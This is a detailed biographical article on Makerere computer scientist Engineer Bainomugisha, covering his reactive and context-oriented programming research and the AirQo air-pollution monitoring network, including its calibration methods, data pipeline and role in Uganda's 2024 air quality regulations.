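# Engineer Bainomugisha, Makerere computer scientist and founder of AirQo

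## Education and programming-language research, to 2012

Engineer Bainomugisha is a Ugandan professor of computer science and the Principal of the College of Computing and Information Sciences (CoCIS) at Makerere University in Kampala. Most people outside the university know him as the founder of AirQo, a project he started there in 2015 to measure air pollution in African cities. "Engineer" is his given name and not a title, though some newspapers shorten it to "Eng". Four terms recur in his later work. PM2.5 means airborne particles 2.5 micrometres across or smaller, which scientists measure in micrograms per cubic metre of air. A reference monitor is an expensive, high-precision instrument that scientists use to check cheaper monitors. A low-cost monitor estimates particle levels, usually from the light the particles scatter. Its readings need calibration, a correction that brings them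 into agreement with those of a reference monitor.

Bainomugisha trained as a designer of programming languages before he worked on air pollution. He grew up in rural Uganda, about 300 kilometres from the capital. In an interview with Wamai and Nashiba for the Makerere University Endowment Fund, he recalled that he first encountered computers and computer science when he enrolled at Makerere. The lab had few machines, and he often woke in the early hours to practise writing software, according to Google's *Meet the man on a mission to clean up Africa’s air pollution*. As a student he built and launched a web-based platform on which students could send each other short messages, much like SMS. He told Wamai and Nashiba that this was before the iPhone and Android. He graduated in 2006 with first-class honours, and Makerere named him both best science graduate and best graduate overall that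 year.

Bainomugisha worked in software development and IT management in Uganda before studying at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium. He earned a master's degree there with great distinction in 2008 and a doctorate with greatest distinction in 2012. One of his Makerere biographies swaps the two years, but the dissertation list of the Software Languages Lab, his research group in Brussels, confirms 2012 for the doctorate. He held research posts at the lab before and after the PhD.

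Much of the lab's work at the time concerned what its members called ambient-oriented programming, which meant languages for mobile devices that connect to each other over wireless networks and then lose the connection. The Software Languages Lab's *Research* page lists eight dissertations on the subject between 2006 and 2013, including his. Four of the other seven authors, Tom Van Cutsem, Jorge Vallejos, Andoni Lombide Carreton and Elisa Gonzalez Boix, also wrote papers with him. Wolfgang De Meuter co-authored all of his main publications from these years.

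### The trouble with callbacks

A phone program has to handle changes whose timing its programmer cannot control, such as the user walking out of Wi-Fi range, the battery running down, or the GPS reporting a new position. Programmers ordinarily do this with callbacks, pieces of code that they register in advance and that the system runs when a particular event occurs.

A single callback is easy to manage. But suppose a map app should download detailed images only when the phone is on Wi-Fi and the battery is above 20 per cent. The programmer writes one callback for the network, another for the battery and a third for the location. Each must check what the others last recorded and redraw the map. If the battery callback omits the redraw, the app will sometimes show the wrong map after the battery crosses the threshold.

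In *A Survey on Reactive Programming* (2013), Bainomugisha, Lombide Carreton and colleagues trace the difficulty, which programmers call "callback hell", to two features of callbacks. Many isolated fragments of code change the same data in an unpredictable order. And because a callback usually returns no value, it can affect the rest of the program only by changing shared data, which makes the order matter. They cite an analysis of Adobe's desktop applications in which event-handling code contributed to nearly half of the reported bugs.

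### iScheme

His first project on phones aimed to give developers another language for writing apps. In 2009 iPhone developers worked mostly in Objective-C, which required them to manage memory by hand. If an app had to communicate with other phones, they also had to write the code to discover those phones, exchange messages with them and recover from failed connections. In June of that year Bainomugisha posted *Bringing Scheme to the iPhone* on Usenet under the name Baino Engineer (2009). It announced that, after a couple of weeks of experiments, he and his colleagues had an interpreter for Scheme, a small and flexible dialect of Lisp, running on the iPhone. He thought it might be among the first to run on phones with Apple's restrictions still in place.

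The port grew into iScheme. The Software Languages Lab built it on its own Scheme implementation and added a bridge to Objective-C, so that a Scheme program could use the phone's GPS, text messages and calls while Scheme managed the memory. A further layer handled communication between devices. In *Bringing Scheme Programming to the iPhone*, Bainomugisha, Vallejos and colleagues (2012) tried iScheme out on an iPod controller, a maps application and a Scrabble-like multiplayer word game. Bainomugisha and Gonzalez Boix supervised the student who built the game, Nick De Cooman. He wrote the rules and networking in iScheme and the screens in Objective-C, and the lab demonstrated the game on one real iPhone and two emulated ones. The demonstration showed that the two languages could share an application, but it provided little evidence of how iScheme would have performed with many players on a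 bad network.

iScheme also kept the event-driven style. A programmer had a more comfortable language in which to write the responses to events, but still had to write them.

### Reactive programming

In reactive programming, the programmer states how one value depends on others, and the language updates it whenever they change, much as a spreadsheet recalculates every formula that uses a changed cell. Bainomugisha and four colleagues at the lab, Lombide Carreton, Van Cutsem, Stijn Mostinckx and De Meuter, surveyed such languages in an article published in ACM Computing Surveys in August 2013. They describe reactive programming as, in essence, embedding the spreadsheet model in a programming language.

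The two main kinds of value are *behaviours* and *events*. A behaviour has a value at every moment and may change continuously. Time is the simplest example, and "ten times the current seconds" is a behaviour computed from it. An event is a stream of separate occurrences, such as key presses. In the map app above, the programmer would write a single definition, "detailed images if on Wi-Fi and battery above 20 per cent", and no callbacks.

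Languages differ in when they recalculate. Fran, a language of the late 1990s from which most of this research descends, *pulls*, meaning that it computes a value only when something needs it. This avoids unnecessary work, but the postponed work can pile up and delay a reaction for an arbitrarily long time. Most newer languages *push*, meaning that they recalculate as soon as a source changes. They react quickly, but they may recalculate values that nothing needs, and may do so in the wrong order.

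The wrong order produces what the literature calls a glitch. Take three values:

- a = 1
- b = a
- c = a + b

At the start a and b are both 1, and c, their sum, is 2. Because b should always equal a, c should always be twice a. When a changes to 2, both b and c need an update. If the language updates c first, it adds the new a (2) to the old b (1) and gets 3. It then updates b to 2 and, because c also depends on b, recalculates c as 4. The final value is right, but c was briefly 3, which is wrong for both the old and the new value of a. An alarm set to sound when c is exactly 3 would already have gone off. The language has also computed c twice.

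The usual solution is to update values in order of dependency. The language keeps a graph with an arrow from each value to every value computed from it, so here the arrows go from a to b, from a to c, and from b to c. It sorts the graph so that each value comes after everything it depends on (a topological sort), which gives a, b, c. When a changes, the language updates the values in that order. It computes c only once, after b, as 2 + 2 = 4, so the 3 never occurs.

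This works as long as one program has access to the whole graph. It fails when a, b and c are on three different phones, because the new value of a may reach the third phone directly, before the second phone has sent its new b. To avoid the glitch, the third phone would have to detect that another message was coming and wait for it, even though the second phone may have lost its connection. Bainomugisha and colleagues concluded that the techniques of the day could not rule out glitches in distributed programs. Of the 15 languages they classified, only three supported distribution. Two of these, Flapjax and AmbientTalk/R, prevented glitches only within a single machine, and the third, Lamport Cells, did not prevent them.

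The survey classifies languages by six properties, two of which are glitches and distribution. It also compares their basic kinds of value, their use of push or pull evaluation, and the way they make ordinary operations such as addition work on changing values. The sixth property is whether changes can flow in both directions, so that a user can enter a temperature in either Celsius or Fahrenheit and the other figure updates. Only two of the 15 languages allowed this, and neither worked out the dependencies automatically. This classification was probably the most useful part for readers who wanted an overview of the field's many languages. A blogger who summarised the article for working programmers in *A Survey on Reactive Programming* (2015) concentrated on the overview and taxonomy and called them "Very helpful for navigating the space!"

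### Flute and the doctoral thesis

Bainomugisha's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Reactive Method Dispatch for Context-Oriented Programming*, applied the idea behind a spreadsheet's updating numbers to the choice of which code should be running. In context-oriented programming, a programmer writes several versions of a procedure for different circumstances (the "context"), and the language selects the one that fits. This selection, called dispatch, normally happens once, when the program calls the procedure.

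Once is too seldom on a phone. A program checks for Wi-Fi, finds it and starts a long upload. If the Wi-Fi then drops, the check is already in the past and nothing repeats it. The programmer can add further checks throughout the upload, together with code that saves the work done so far and restores it later, but this is laborious and easy to get wrong. Bainomugisha, Vallejos Vargas and colleagues (2012), in *Interruptible Context-dependent Executions*, proposed that the language should do all of it. Their paper introduced Flute, a language in which a procedure may run only while its stated context holds, and it lists "reactive dispatching" among its keywords. With the upload as an illustration, the mechanism goes like this:

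1. The programmer writes one version of the procedure for Wi-Fi, which sends full-size photographs, and one for the mobile network, which sends small previews. Each carries its condition.
2. When the program calls the procedure, Flute looks at the current context and starts the version whose condition is true.
3. The context is a reactive value, so it stays up to date while the procedure runs.
4. The Wi-Fi fails in the middle of the seventh photograph. Flute interrupts the Wi-Fi version promptly, wherever it has got to, and keeps its state.
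5. Flute starts the version that suits the new context, and the previews go out over the mobile network.
6. The Wi-Fi returns, and the first version resumes at the seventh photograph.

The programmer writes the two versions and their conditions. Flute does the watching, the stopping and the saving.

In 2012 he also co-authored *Context-oriented Programming for Customizable SaaS Applications* with Truyen, Cardozo and others. They moved context-oriented programming from phones to cloud software, where the "context" is the customer whose request the program is serving. They used ContextJ, a context-oriented language, to give different customers different variants of one application. ContextJ proved more flexible than Guice, Google's tool for the same purpose, and about as fast.

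Flute's most debatable feature is the prompt interruption. It does no harm to a photograph upload, but stopping a payment or a moving robot halfway may do a great deal, and the saved state may no longer match the world by the time the old context returns. Later researchers handled the same problem differently. *Event-driven Adaptation in COP* (Degano, Ferrari and Galletta, 2016) gives the example of a museum visitor who is paying for a ticket by text message when the phone signal disappears. The paper's language first runs a handler that connects the phone to Wi-Fi, then checks whether the original condition still holds. If it does not, the language repeats the whole choice, and the visitor pays through the web page.

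Inoue, Aotani and Igarashi (2017), in *A DSL for Compensable and Interruptible Executions*, call Flute the most closely related of the earlier languages for programs that respond to sudden changes of context. Their own language, ContextWorkflow, also represents the context as a reactive value, but it checks the context only between steps that must run without interruption. For each step, the programmer supplies a second action that compensates for it. When a robot exploring a maze runs short of time, for example, the program runs these second actions in reverse order to return the robot to its starting point. Inoue and colleagues see Flute as emphasising changes in a program's behaviour when the context changes, while they care more about how to interrupt a program and repair what it left unfinished. They do not present ContextWorkflow as a descendant of Flute, so the paper is evidence only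 that Flute had become a point of comparison.

Their first version could not suspend a task and resume it later, which Flute was designed to do. They left this for future work, and *ContextWorkflow* (Inoue, Aotani and Igarashi, 2018) added it the following year. A decade after the Flute paper appeared, *Programming language implementations for context-oriented self-adaptive systems* (2022), an article in Information and Software Technology, cited it.

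## Return to Makerere and the first AirQo monitors, 2012 to 2019

After his postdoctoral work in Brussels, Bainomugisha returned to Makerere's computer science department. His Makerere University staff page, *Engineer Bainomugisha*, doesn't give a date for the return, but it was probably between 2012 and 2015, the year his team installed its first air-quality monitor in Kampala.

He told Wamai and Nashiba that he had noticed how polluted Kampala was when he lived there as an undergraduate. In a 2020 interview with The Conversation, Bainomugisha listed the causes of the pollution. More than 90 per cent of the city's households cooked with charcoal or firewood. Only about 30 per cent of the road network was paved, and the rest gave off dust. Until 2018 the average vehicle was more than 15 years old. Residents also burned rubbish in the open. He put particle levels at about five times the World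 Health Organization's guideline.

### Who started AirQo

Michael Smith, a researcher who later worked at the University of Sheffield, bought the first sensor while lecturing at Makerere for a couple of terms in 2014. He cycled to work, and in a post for the Urban Flows observatory in Sheffield he recalled that he worried about car crashes and air pollution and set his two master's students to monitor them. He had no budget and a salary of $800 a month, so he chose the cheapest particle sensor he could find, a Shinyei PPD42NS. He hoped it would at least show relative changes across the city and over time.

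Only the US Embassy was monitoring Kampala's air, with its own instrument, according to *Gaussian Process Models for Low Cost Air Quality Monitoring*, by Smith, Ssematimba and colleagues. Smith remembered no monitoring at all. In a set of slides titled *Air Pollution*, he counted only two earlier papers on the subject. The obstacle was cost. A conventional monitoring station costs between $50,000 and $250,000 to set up, according to *AirQo sensor kit*, by Bainomugisha, Ssematimba and colleagues (2023).

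When Smith left, Bainomugisha took over as principal investigator. He recruited Joel Ssematimba to develop the hardware, and the Development Impact Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for more sensors. The Embassy of Sweden's *Researcher at Makerere University one of 20 to win Google AI Impact* (2019) traces AirQo to Makerere's Software Systems Centre, which Sweden's development agency funded, and to BRIGHT, a Swedish-backed research project on which Bainomugisha was a principal investigator.

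These accounts are compatible. Smith had a single sensor and a student project, and Bainomugisha found the people and money to turn it into something that lasted, so it is fair to call him AirQo's founder. But the usual story, repeated in *Makerere's AirQo named Earthshot Prize finalist* (Serugo, 2026), leaves Smith out and goes straight from Bainomugisha's move to Kampala to the creation of AirQo.

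### From Binos to production

The team built and deployed its first prototype, Binos, in 2015. Ssematimba assembled the electronics and solar charging, wrote the software for the Arduino controllers and kept adjusting the design to Kampala's heat, dust and humidity. Pius Kavuma of Makerere's AI Lab helped with 3D printing. The team replaced the Shinyei sensor with a better one from the British firm Alphasense, and later switched to pairs of Plantower PMS5003 sensors, which cost $11 each in the 2023 parts list. Deo Okure installed monitors on rooftops with Bainomugisha and Ssematimba, and later wrote with them about the system's design.

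In 2017 the team deployed a version of the monitor that could be carried on a boda boda, one of Kampala's motorcycle taxis. Smith's slides show an early one with the motorcycle's driver, Ssekanjako John. A monitor on a motorcycle can sample many places in a day, including areas away from the roads, where a fixed monitor would be hard to install.

The Independent (2023) and Nexus Media's *MUK Students Develop Low-Cost Air Quality Monitor to Help African Cities* both date production of the monitors to 2019. Bainomugisha says the network began in 2018, so some of its monitors must have been prototypes or made in small batches.

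The team had first tried cheap monitors from other manufacturers. Many of these were designed for places with constant electricity, WiFi and fairly clean surroundings, none of which Kampala reliably had. The 2023 hardware paper describes how the team's fifth-generation device handles these conditions.

The monitor runs on mains electricity or two small solar panels, with a battery for the night and for power cuts. Monitors on motorcycles needed a separate solution. Bainomugisha, Ssematimba and Okure (2023) explain in *Design Considerations for a Distributed Low-Cost Air Quality Sensing System* that many boda bodas (motorcycle taxis) have badly maintained batteries and make very short trips, so the charging system has to draw on the alternator.

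The monitor sends its data over the mobile phone network. It averages sixty samples into one reading and sends a reading about every minute and a half. Depending on the battery level, it can instead save five readings and send them together. It uses about 20 megabytes of data a month. A memory card can store the readings where the signal is poor.

Dust was the hardest of the three to design for, because a particle monitor has to let in the air it measures. The team made the enclosure's vents larger than the sensor's inlet so that air flows easily. They shaped the enclosure to keep out rain and insects and to reduce the dust that settles inside. Installers must leave open space around the monitor, because dust clings to a monitor mounted flat against a surface.

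### How the sensor works and why it misreads

The sensor inside is an optical particle counter. A small fan draws air past a laser, and a detector records the light each particle scatters. Larger particles generally scatter more light, so the device can count the particles and sort them by size.

PM2.5 is a weight per cubic metre, but the counter does not weigh particles. To convert its counts into micrograms, it relies on built-in assumptions about the particles, including how many there are of each size. Errors in size matter greatly because mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so a particle 26 per cent wider is twice as heavy. In *Machine Learning for a Low-cost Air Pollution Network*, Smith, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) thought that the assumptions were probably wrong for Kampala, where road surfaces, cooking fires, burning rubbish and diesel generators all add particles of their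 own.

Humidity causes a different error, because particles in damp air absorb water, swell and scatter more light, so the counter reports too much PM2.5. Coarse dust that builds up inside the counter makes it report too little. A graph in the 2019 paper shows one Kampala monitor's readings falling as dust clogged it, although the PM2.5 around it stayed mostly between 10 and 40 micrograms. The readings recovered after maintenance in May. No reference monitor stood beside it, so the graph cannot show how large the error was at any moment.

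A fixed factory correction would not be enough, because one error pushes readings up and the other pushes them down. Averaging readings from more cheap sensors would not be enough either. Smith suspected that the sensors would all share the same bias.

### Calibration by motorcycle taxi

The remedy is to compare each monitor regularly with a reference monitor. The team could not keep taking dozens of monitors down from roofs and lamp-posts, and reference instruments are too expensive and delicate to carry around the city. Boda bodas made the comparison practical, since a monitor on a motorcycle can be taken to the reference first and to the fixed monitors afterwards.

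Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

1. A motorcycle monitor reads 60 beside a reference monitor that reads 40. Its factor is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5.
2. The driver parks beside a fixed monitor across town. The motorcycle monitor now reads 90, so the true level there is 90 ÷ 1.5 = 60.
3. The fixed monitor reads 48 at that moment. Its factor is 48 ÷ 60 = 0.8, although it has never been near the reference.

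The method gives wrong results if the motorcycle monitor's factor drifts in the meantime. Suppose dust has lowered it from 1.5 to 1.2. A reading of 90 then corresponds to a true level of 75, and the fixed monitor's real factor is 48 ÷ 75 = 0.64. Anyone still using 0.8 will underestimate the pollution at that site by 20 per cent until the next visit.

The 2019 paper was an attempt to handle such drift and to state how uncertain each correction is. Its four co-authors were Smith and Mauricio Álvarez at Sheffield, and Ssematimba and Bainomugisha at Makerere. Álvarez had already published on the kind of statistical model they used. They write each reading as

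y(t) = wᵢ(t) × f(t) + ε

where y(t) is the reading of monitor i at time t, f(t) is the true PM2.5 at its location, wᵢ(t) is the monitor's factor at that time and ε is random noise. A reference monitor has a factor of 1.

The equation cannot be solved on its own, because a reading of 90 could come from dirty air and an accurate monitor, or from cleaner air and a monitor that reads high. Smith and colleagues supply the missing information by assuming that pollution varies smoothly, so that two monitors close together at about the same time are measuring nearly the same pollution. They express this assumption with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown curve or surface in which nearby points tend to have similar values. Given measurements at some points, it estimates the values at others, with a margin of error that widens with distance from the measurements. This suited the city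 government, the Kampala Capital City Authority, which worked with the team on the requirements for the model. The model had to give predictions for any location and try to state their uncertainty.

In the simpler version each monitor has one constant factor, a. The expected covariance of two readings, a measure of how closely they rise and fall together, is

aᵢ × aⱼ × k(d)

Here k(d) is largest when the readings are close in space and time and falls towards zero as the distance d between them grows. With the reference's factor fixed at 1, the software searches for the values of the other factors that make the actual readings most probable. A monitor that has never been beside the reference still gets a factor if a mobile monitor has been beside both. This version does not properly estimate the uncertainty of the factors.

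The fuller version therefore lets each factor change over time, modelling it with its own Gaussian process. To keep the computation manageable, the model represents the unknown factors at a limited number of time points and interpolates between them. It then uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling technique, to draw many combinations of factors and pollution levels that are consistent with the readings. The closer together the draws are, the more precise the estimate is.

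All of this assumes that a monitor's error multiplies the true value by some factor, with nothing added or subtracted, and that the factor is the same everywhere in the city. If every cheap monitor in one district under-read the smoke from burning tyres, for example, comparing them with each other would never reveal the error. Detecting it would take a reference instrument in that district.

### What the tests found

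The paper's results come from simulations because the team had not yet deployed the reference instruments it needed for a real test. In the smaller simulation, a monitor that reads three times too high starts beside a reference instrument and then moves away. The model's uncertainty about the size of this error grows after they separate, as it should.

The larger simulation had a reference, four fixed low-cost monitors and two mobile ones that travelled between them. The model recovered most of the pollution levels fairly well. It did worse on two fixed monitors that depended on the first mobile monitor, which had perhaps spent too little time at the reference. Long chains of comparisons produced very large uncertainty. The team went back to constant factors for this simulation, so the paper never tested a whole network with drifting monitors, which was the problem in Kampala.

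The team, again including Bainomugisha and Ssematimba, returned to the problem with real data in *Modelling calibration uncertainty in networks of environmental sensors* (Smith, Ross and colleagues, 2022). They examined a low-cost monitor ten metres from the US Embassy's instrument and found that its multiplying factor stayed roughly steady, between 0.85 and 0.95. An offset, an amount added to or subtracted from every reading, seemed to drift instead. The 2019 equation does not include this offset.

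They also stopped estimating the pollution and the correction factors together, because the sampling worked badly as the network grew. The new method uses only which two monitors met, when they met, and what each one read, not where they were. In the Kampala tests, it still corrected readings by multiplying them by a factor.

Those tests used 51 monitors and about 40,000 averaged pairs of readings from July 2020 to February 2021. For the main test, the team falsified the readings of one of its two reference monitors by multiplying them by a factor that rose from 1 to 1.83 over 69 days. The method had to detect this from the other monitors' visits. It cut the average error from 12.7 micrograms to 5.5, compared with 8.7 for an older method that follows a single chain of comparisons.

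On a real low-cost monitor with no artificial drift, the new method reduced the average error only slightly, from 15.08 micrograms to 14.87. The monitor was new and under-read by only about 6 per cent, so there was little for a multiplying factor to correct, and most of the error was presumably noise. The method can find a large drift, but 69 days of data were not enough to show how much it would improve an ageing, dusty monitor over a year or two.

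The 2019 paper also discusses the network's possible harms. It warns that officials might use the data to restrict cooking with solid fuel, on which vulnerable people depend, and that the motorcycle data could expose drivers' movements. It notes that monitoring only outdoor air is unfair to women, given the roles of men and women in Ugandan society. It also questions whether the money might have done more good elsewhere, and answers mainly that the project trains researchers as well.

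### The Google AI Impact Challenge

In May 2019 AirQo won a grant in the Google AI Impact Challenge, a competition for organisations that wanted to use AI on social and environmental problems. Makerere had proposed to track and predict pollution patterns in Kampala with low-cost sensors, as Techweez (2019) reported. Google chose 20 projects from 2,602 applications in 119 countries and divided $25 million among them. According to the Swedish embassy, AirQo was the only winner from Africa.

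Makerere University (2019) put AirQo's share at $1.3 million. PC Tech Magazine's *AirQo Wins $1.25M Grant From Google’s AI Impact Challenge* (2019) gives $1.25 million, which may be the same sum before rounding. The money was meant to extend the network and use AI to make forecasts more accurate. The university also wanted to raise public awareness and inform policy. Google added cloud computing credit, consulting and coaching from its AI specialists.

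AirQo had about 50 solar-powered monitors in Kampala and other Ugandan towns at the time, according to Dispatch's *Makerere wins USD$1.3m grant from Google to monitor urban air quality* (2019). Bainomugisha told reporters that the team had shown it was possible to build "a robust network" with few resources. The hardware was robust enough to run on rooftops and motorcycles, but it was too early to call the measurements robust. The calibration paper, which acknowledges funding from Google, still lists deploying reference instruments among the next steps. In the 2020 interview, Bainomugisha said the team had deployed more than 80 monitors across Uganda.

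## AirQo across African cities, 2020 to 2026

By 2020 AirQo's monitors had spread beyond Kampala. *Seeing the air in detail* (Sserunjogi, Ssematimba and colleagues, 2022) contains readings from 68 stations across Uganda, the earliest from January 2019. From about 2022 AirQo expanded to cities in other countries, including Kisumu and Nairobi in Kenya, Dakar in Senegal and Douala in Cameroon. In 2023 it helped start CLEAN-Air, a network of organisations that work on air quality in Africa.

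### Size and cost of the network

Published counts of AirQo's monitors differ mostly because they measure different things. Adong, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2022), in *Applying machine learning for large scale field calibration*, put the whole network at over 120 devices. In July 2025 Bainomugisha told reporters in Nairobi that the project had deployed about 600 across the continent in ten years (Etyang, 2025, *At least 600 air quality monitors deployed across Africa*). This running total presumably includes monitors that have since failed or been removed. A month later Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of a Scalable Data Pipeline*, counted roughly 400 active sensors. Serugo reported that AirQo was operating more than 500 by October 2026.

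Greater Kampala alone had 130 low-cost sensors by then, according to *Makerere’s sensors bring air-quality Monitoring to African cities* (Tenywa, 2026). AirQo had set them up with the National Environment Management Authority (NEMA), Uganda's environmental regulator, and the two planned to reach 200.

The number of countries is less certain. Tenywa lists Kenya, Ghana and South Africa as countries outside Uganda with AirQo sensors. According to ITWeb Africa's *AI helps African universities tackle air pollution*, the project works with authorities in 24 countries, but an authority can work with AirQo without having any of its monitors. Bainomugisha told Tenywa that as many as 40 cities in 10 countries wanted the sensors.

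Each AirQo sensor reportedly costs about $150, while some conventional monitors cost up to $40,000. The sensors would not replace conventional monitors, because the two differ in capability, precision and regulatory use, and AirQo needs reference monitors to calibrate its sensors.

### Correcting hundreds of monitors

The 2019 method, which used motorcycle taxis to calibrate the monitors, estimated a separate correction for each one. The team used a simpler method for the larger network. Adong and colleagues took readings from low-cost AirQo monitors placed beside a reference monitor and trained a model to correct them to match the reference readings. Models of this kind also account for conditions such as temperature and humidity.

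For PM2.5 the team chose a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. Each tree reaches its estimate through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the humidity is above 80 per cent. The forest cut the average error from 14.6 micrograms to 4.6. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives large misses more weight, fell from 18.6 to 7.2, at a site where the reference averaged 37.8. The resulting estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a badly polluted neighbourhood from a cleaner one, but not to determine from a single reading whether a site is at 33 or 37.

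The team then applied the model to the whole network. Adong and colleagues had checked that it carried over between monitors and between sites, which is the right test for a new device. That test is a weaker guide for a monitor that has gathered dust on a roof for two years, because a general correction can't account for how far an individual device has drifted.

### From a monitor to a published reading

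The 2025 paper by Sserunjogi and colleagues, with Bainomugisha as the last of its ten authors, describes the software that handles the readings. For a low-cost monitor it works like this:

1. The monitor sends its readings over the mobile network to ThingSpeak, an online service that collects data from such devices.
2. A scheduling program, Apache Airflow, fetches the last hour's readings, removes outliers and checks that the rest are in the right format.
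3. It averages each monitor's readings into one figure for the hour.
4. It fetches the hour's weather from outside services and attaches it to the averages.
5. The calibration model corrects the figures.
6. Airflow sends the corrected figures to AirQo's interface for users, to a Google database for storage and analysis, and to a message queue, Apache Kafka.
7. Other programs collect the figures from the queue or the database. Some pass them to phone apps and public dashboards. Another uses trained models to forecast pollution over the short term.

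Airflow runs these tasks in order of dependency, so calibration starts only after the hourly averages and weather data have arrived. The reactive languages in Bainomugisha's survey used a similar ordering to avoid glitches.

The queue protects data when part of the system fails. If the program that feeds the phone app stops for ten minutes, the figures wait in Kafka and the program picks them up when it restarts. A monitor that loses its signal may send its readings hours later, so the system also goes back every day to fill gaps in the record.

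The data record has many gaps. Between March and June 2025, AirQo's monitors supplied data for a little over 70 per cent of hours. Coverage from the company IQAir's monitors, whose data the system also takes in, fell from 64.5 per cent in April to 39.3 per cent in June. Coverage from the reference monitors fell from 71.8 per cent in April to 58.5 per cent in May, after some were taken out of service on official orders.

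Sserunjogi and colleagues report a "calibration success rate" of about 99.9 per cent. This is the share of hours with raw data for which the software produced a calibrated figure. It does not measure accuracy, since even a badly wrong correction would count as a success. They call the system low-latency but do not report the time from measurement to publication or the accuracy of the forecasts.

The team's estimate of 5.76 million raw entries a month is generous because it assumes that 400 sensors run without a break. That many sensors would give 288,000 hourly averages in a 30-day month, but the system recorded between 133,000 and 160,000. It runs on modest hardware for the job, with four virtual machines of four processors each. One machine often ran above 70 per cent of its capacity and sometimes close to 100, and the team identified this as a possible bottleneck.

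### What researchers did with the data

The 2022 dataset, which anyone can download, contains 506,164 hourly records from low-cost monitors and 3,364 from one reference monitor, up to the end of 2020. PM2.5 averaged 37.4 micrograms per cubic metre in the low-cost records, more than seven times the World Health Organization's annual guideline of 5. To protect the people who host monitors, Sserunjogi and colleagues moved each station's published coordinates by 50 to 110 metres. The shift matters little on a map of the city, but it could distort the results of a study of how pollution falls with distance from a road.

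The stations also joined on different dates, so the averages of all 2019 records and all 2020 records cover different sets of places, and the difference between them is not a trend.

In 2021, Coker and colleagues published a land-use regression study that used AirQo's network to estimate pollution in places without monitors. The method relates pollution at monitored sites to their surroundings, then applies that relationship elsewhere. The team used monthly PM2.5 averages for 2020 from 23 AirQo monitors in central and eastern Uganda. The most useful predictors were rainfall, the share of people cooking with solid fuels, distance to Lake Victoria, and the amount of greenery within 500 metres.

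They compared linear regression with eight machine-learning methods, training each on 80 per cent of the data and testing it on the rest, five times. The best was gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. It explained 84 per cent of the variation in monthly PM2.5, with an RMSE of 7.65 micrograms, while the worst model explained 24 per cent.

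The 84 per cent probably overstates how well the method would map new places. Random splits of monthly averages can put a site's March average in the training data and its April average in the test data. A model can then do well by learning what is normal for that site, which it could not do in a town without a monitor. Leaving out whole sites would be a harder test. The preprint, *Using a Network of Locally Developed Low Cost Particulate Matter Sensors* (2020), covered 22 sites between May 2019 and February 2020, and a different kind of model came first, with 92 per cent. With only about two dozen sites, the best model and its score can also change with the months chosen.

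Researchers later combined data from the monitors with satellite data. *East African City Centers Show Lower PM2.5 Levels than Their Suburbs* used AirQo data from ten Ugandan stations between 2019 and 2023, along with data from reference monitors in Kampala and Nairobi, to make daily maps at one-kilometre resolution. A single monitor in a city centre could not have shown the difference between centres and suburbs.

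### Uganda's air quality regulations

Bainomugisha has long argued that governments will not prioritize a problem unless they have data on it. He made this case at a 2022 event covered in Devex's *How data is changing the narrative on air pollution in Uganda*. In Uganda, AirQo took its data to NEMA and the Kampala Capital City Authority. On 26 April 2024, the government published the country's first air quality regulations, *The National Environment (Air Quality Standards) Regulations, 2024*.

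It is difficult to say how much AirQo shaped the regulations. In an article for the World Economic Forum, Bainomugisha, Hasenkopf and Weller write that AirQo worked "hand-in-hand" with NEMA and the city authority to formulate them and put them into operation. AirQo's entry in the Schwarzenegger Climate Initiative's *Clean Air for African Cities* says only that its work contributed, and Tenywa also credits it with a contribution. AirQo plainly helped, but the broader claim comes from its founder, and none of these sources identifies a rule that would have been different without it.

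The regulations limit PM2.5 to an average of 25 micrograms per cubic metre over a year and 35 over 24 hours. Factories must keep within emission limits, install and calibrate continuous emissions monitors, and report to NEMA every year. Imported vehicles must also meet emission limits. Most vehicles need an emissions test every 12 months, and private cars at least every two years. Nobody may burn rubbish in the open in a way that breaches the air standards.

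NEMA must run a national monitoring programme, and cities must write air quality plans, carry them out and review them at least every two years. The responsible agencies must put monitors in places prone to pollution and keep them calibrated, which gives a network like AirQo's an obvious use.

NEMA can order a polluter to make improvements, seize vehicles or close a factory. A company that fails to install monitoring equipment faces a fine of up to a billion shillings, about $240,000 at the exchange rate Tenywa uses. An individual faces a fine of up to 400 million shillings, four years in prison, or both. But when monitoring shows that an area's air exceeds the limits, NEMA or the responsible agency "may" draw up a short-term action plan, so officials can lawfully decide against one even when readings are dangerous.

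A year after publication, NEMA was still preparing to enforce the air quality regulations, according to the Parliament of Uganda's *Air quality regulations to be enforced* (2025). NEMA's executive director, Barirega Akankwasah, promised a two-year grace period for engines below the Euro 4 emissions standard. The agency had 16 environment inspectors and had filled 44 of the 150 approved posts in its environment protection force. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reported that a first cohort of the force had completed its training by September 2026. NEMA had also told industries to install monitors, and it was working with AirQo so that firms that could not afford high-grade monitors could use low-cost ones.

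That arrangement will help NEMA identify which factories to visit. Basing a fine on the low-cost reading alone would be risky because errors remain after calibration. NEMA had acquired about 30 high-grade monitors to place around the country, and these could supply firmer evidence.

AirQo also helped to train the officials. At a two-day workshop that NEMA held with AirQo and other partners, environment officers from the main cities discussed how to apply the regulations. Melina Platas of NYU Abu Dhabi presented a survey in which 80 per cent of respondents preferred to receive air quality information by text message and 40 per cent were willing to report polluters.

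A PM2.5 monitor measures the amount of fine particles in the air but cannot distinguish charcoal smoke from exhaust. In October 2026, Kampala's city authority was finishing a study of how much each source contributes, according to Kisakye (2026), in *KCCA undertakes source apportionment studies for air pollution*. Barirega already attributes about 60 per cent of Uganda's air pollution to transport, including dust from unpaved roads, and 11 per cent to industry.

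The answer will affect poor households. The same week, police announced operations against charcoal traders on environmental grounds, and the Speaker of Parliament had the operations suspended until people had alternatives. Kisakye does not link the police action to air quality data, but it resembles the restriction on cooking fuel that Bainomugisha and his co-authors warned of in 2019.

### Whether the air is cleaner

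Barirega says Kampala's air is improving. He mainly cites readings from a high-grade monitor in the city, which recorded 28 micrograms of PM2.5, compared with 40 to 45 several years earlier. NEMA's website describes the country's air as "greatly improved", with an average of 35.

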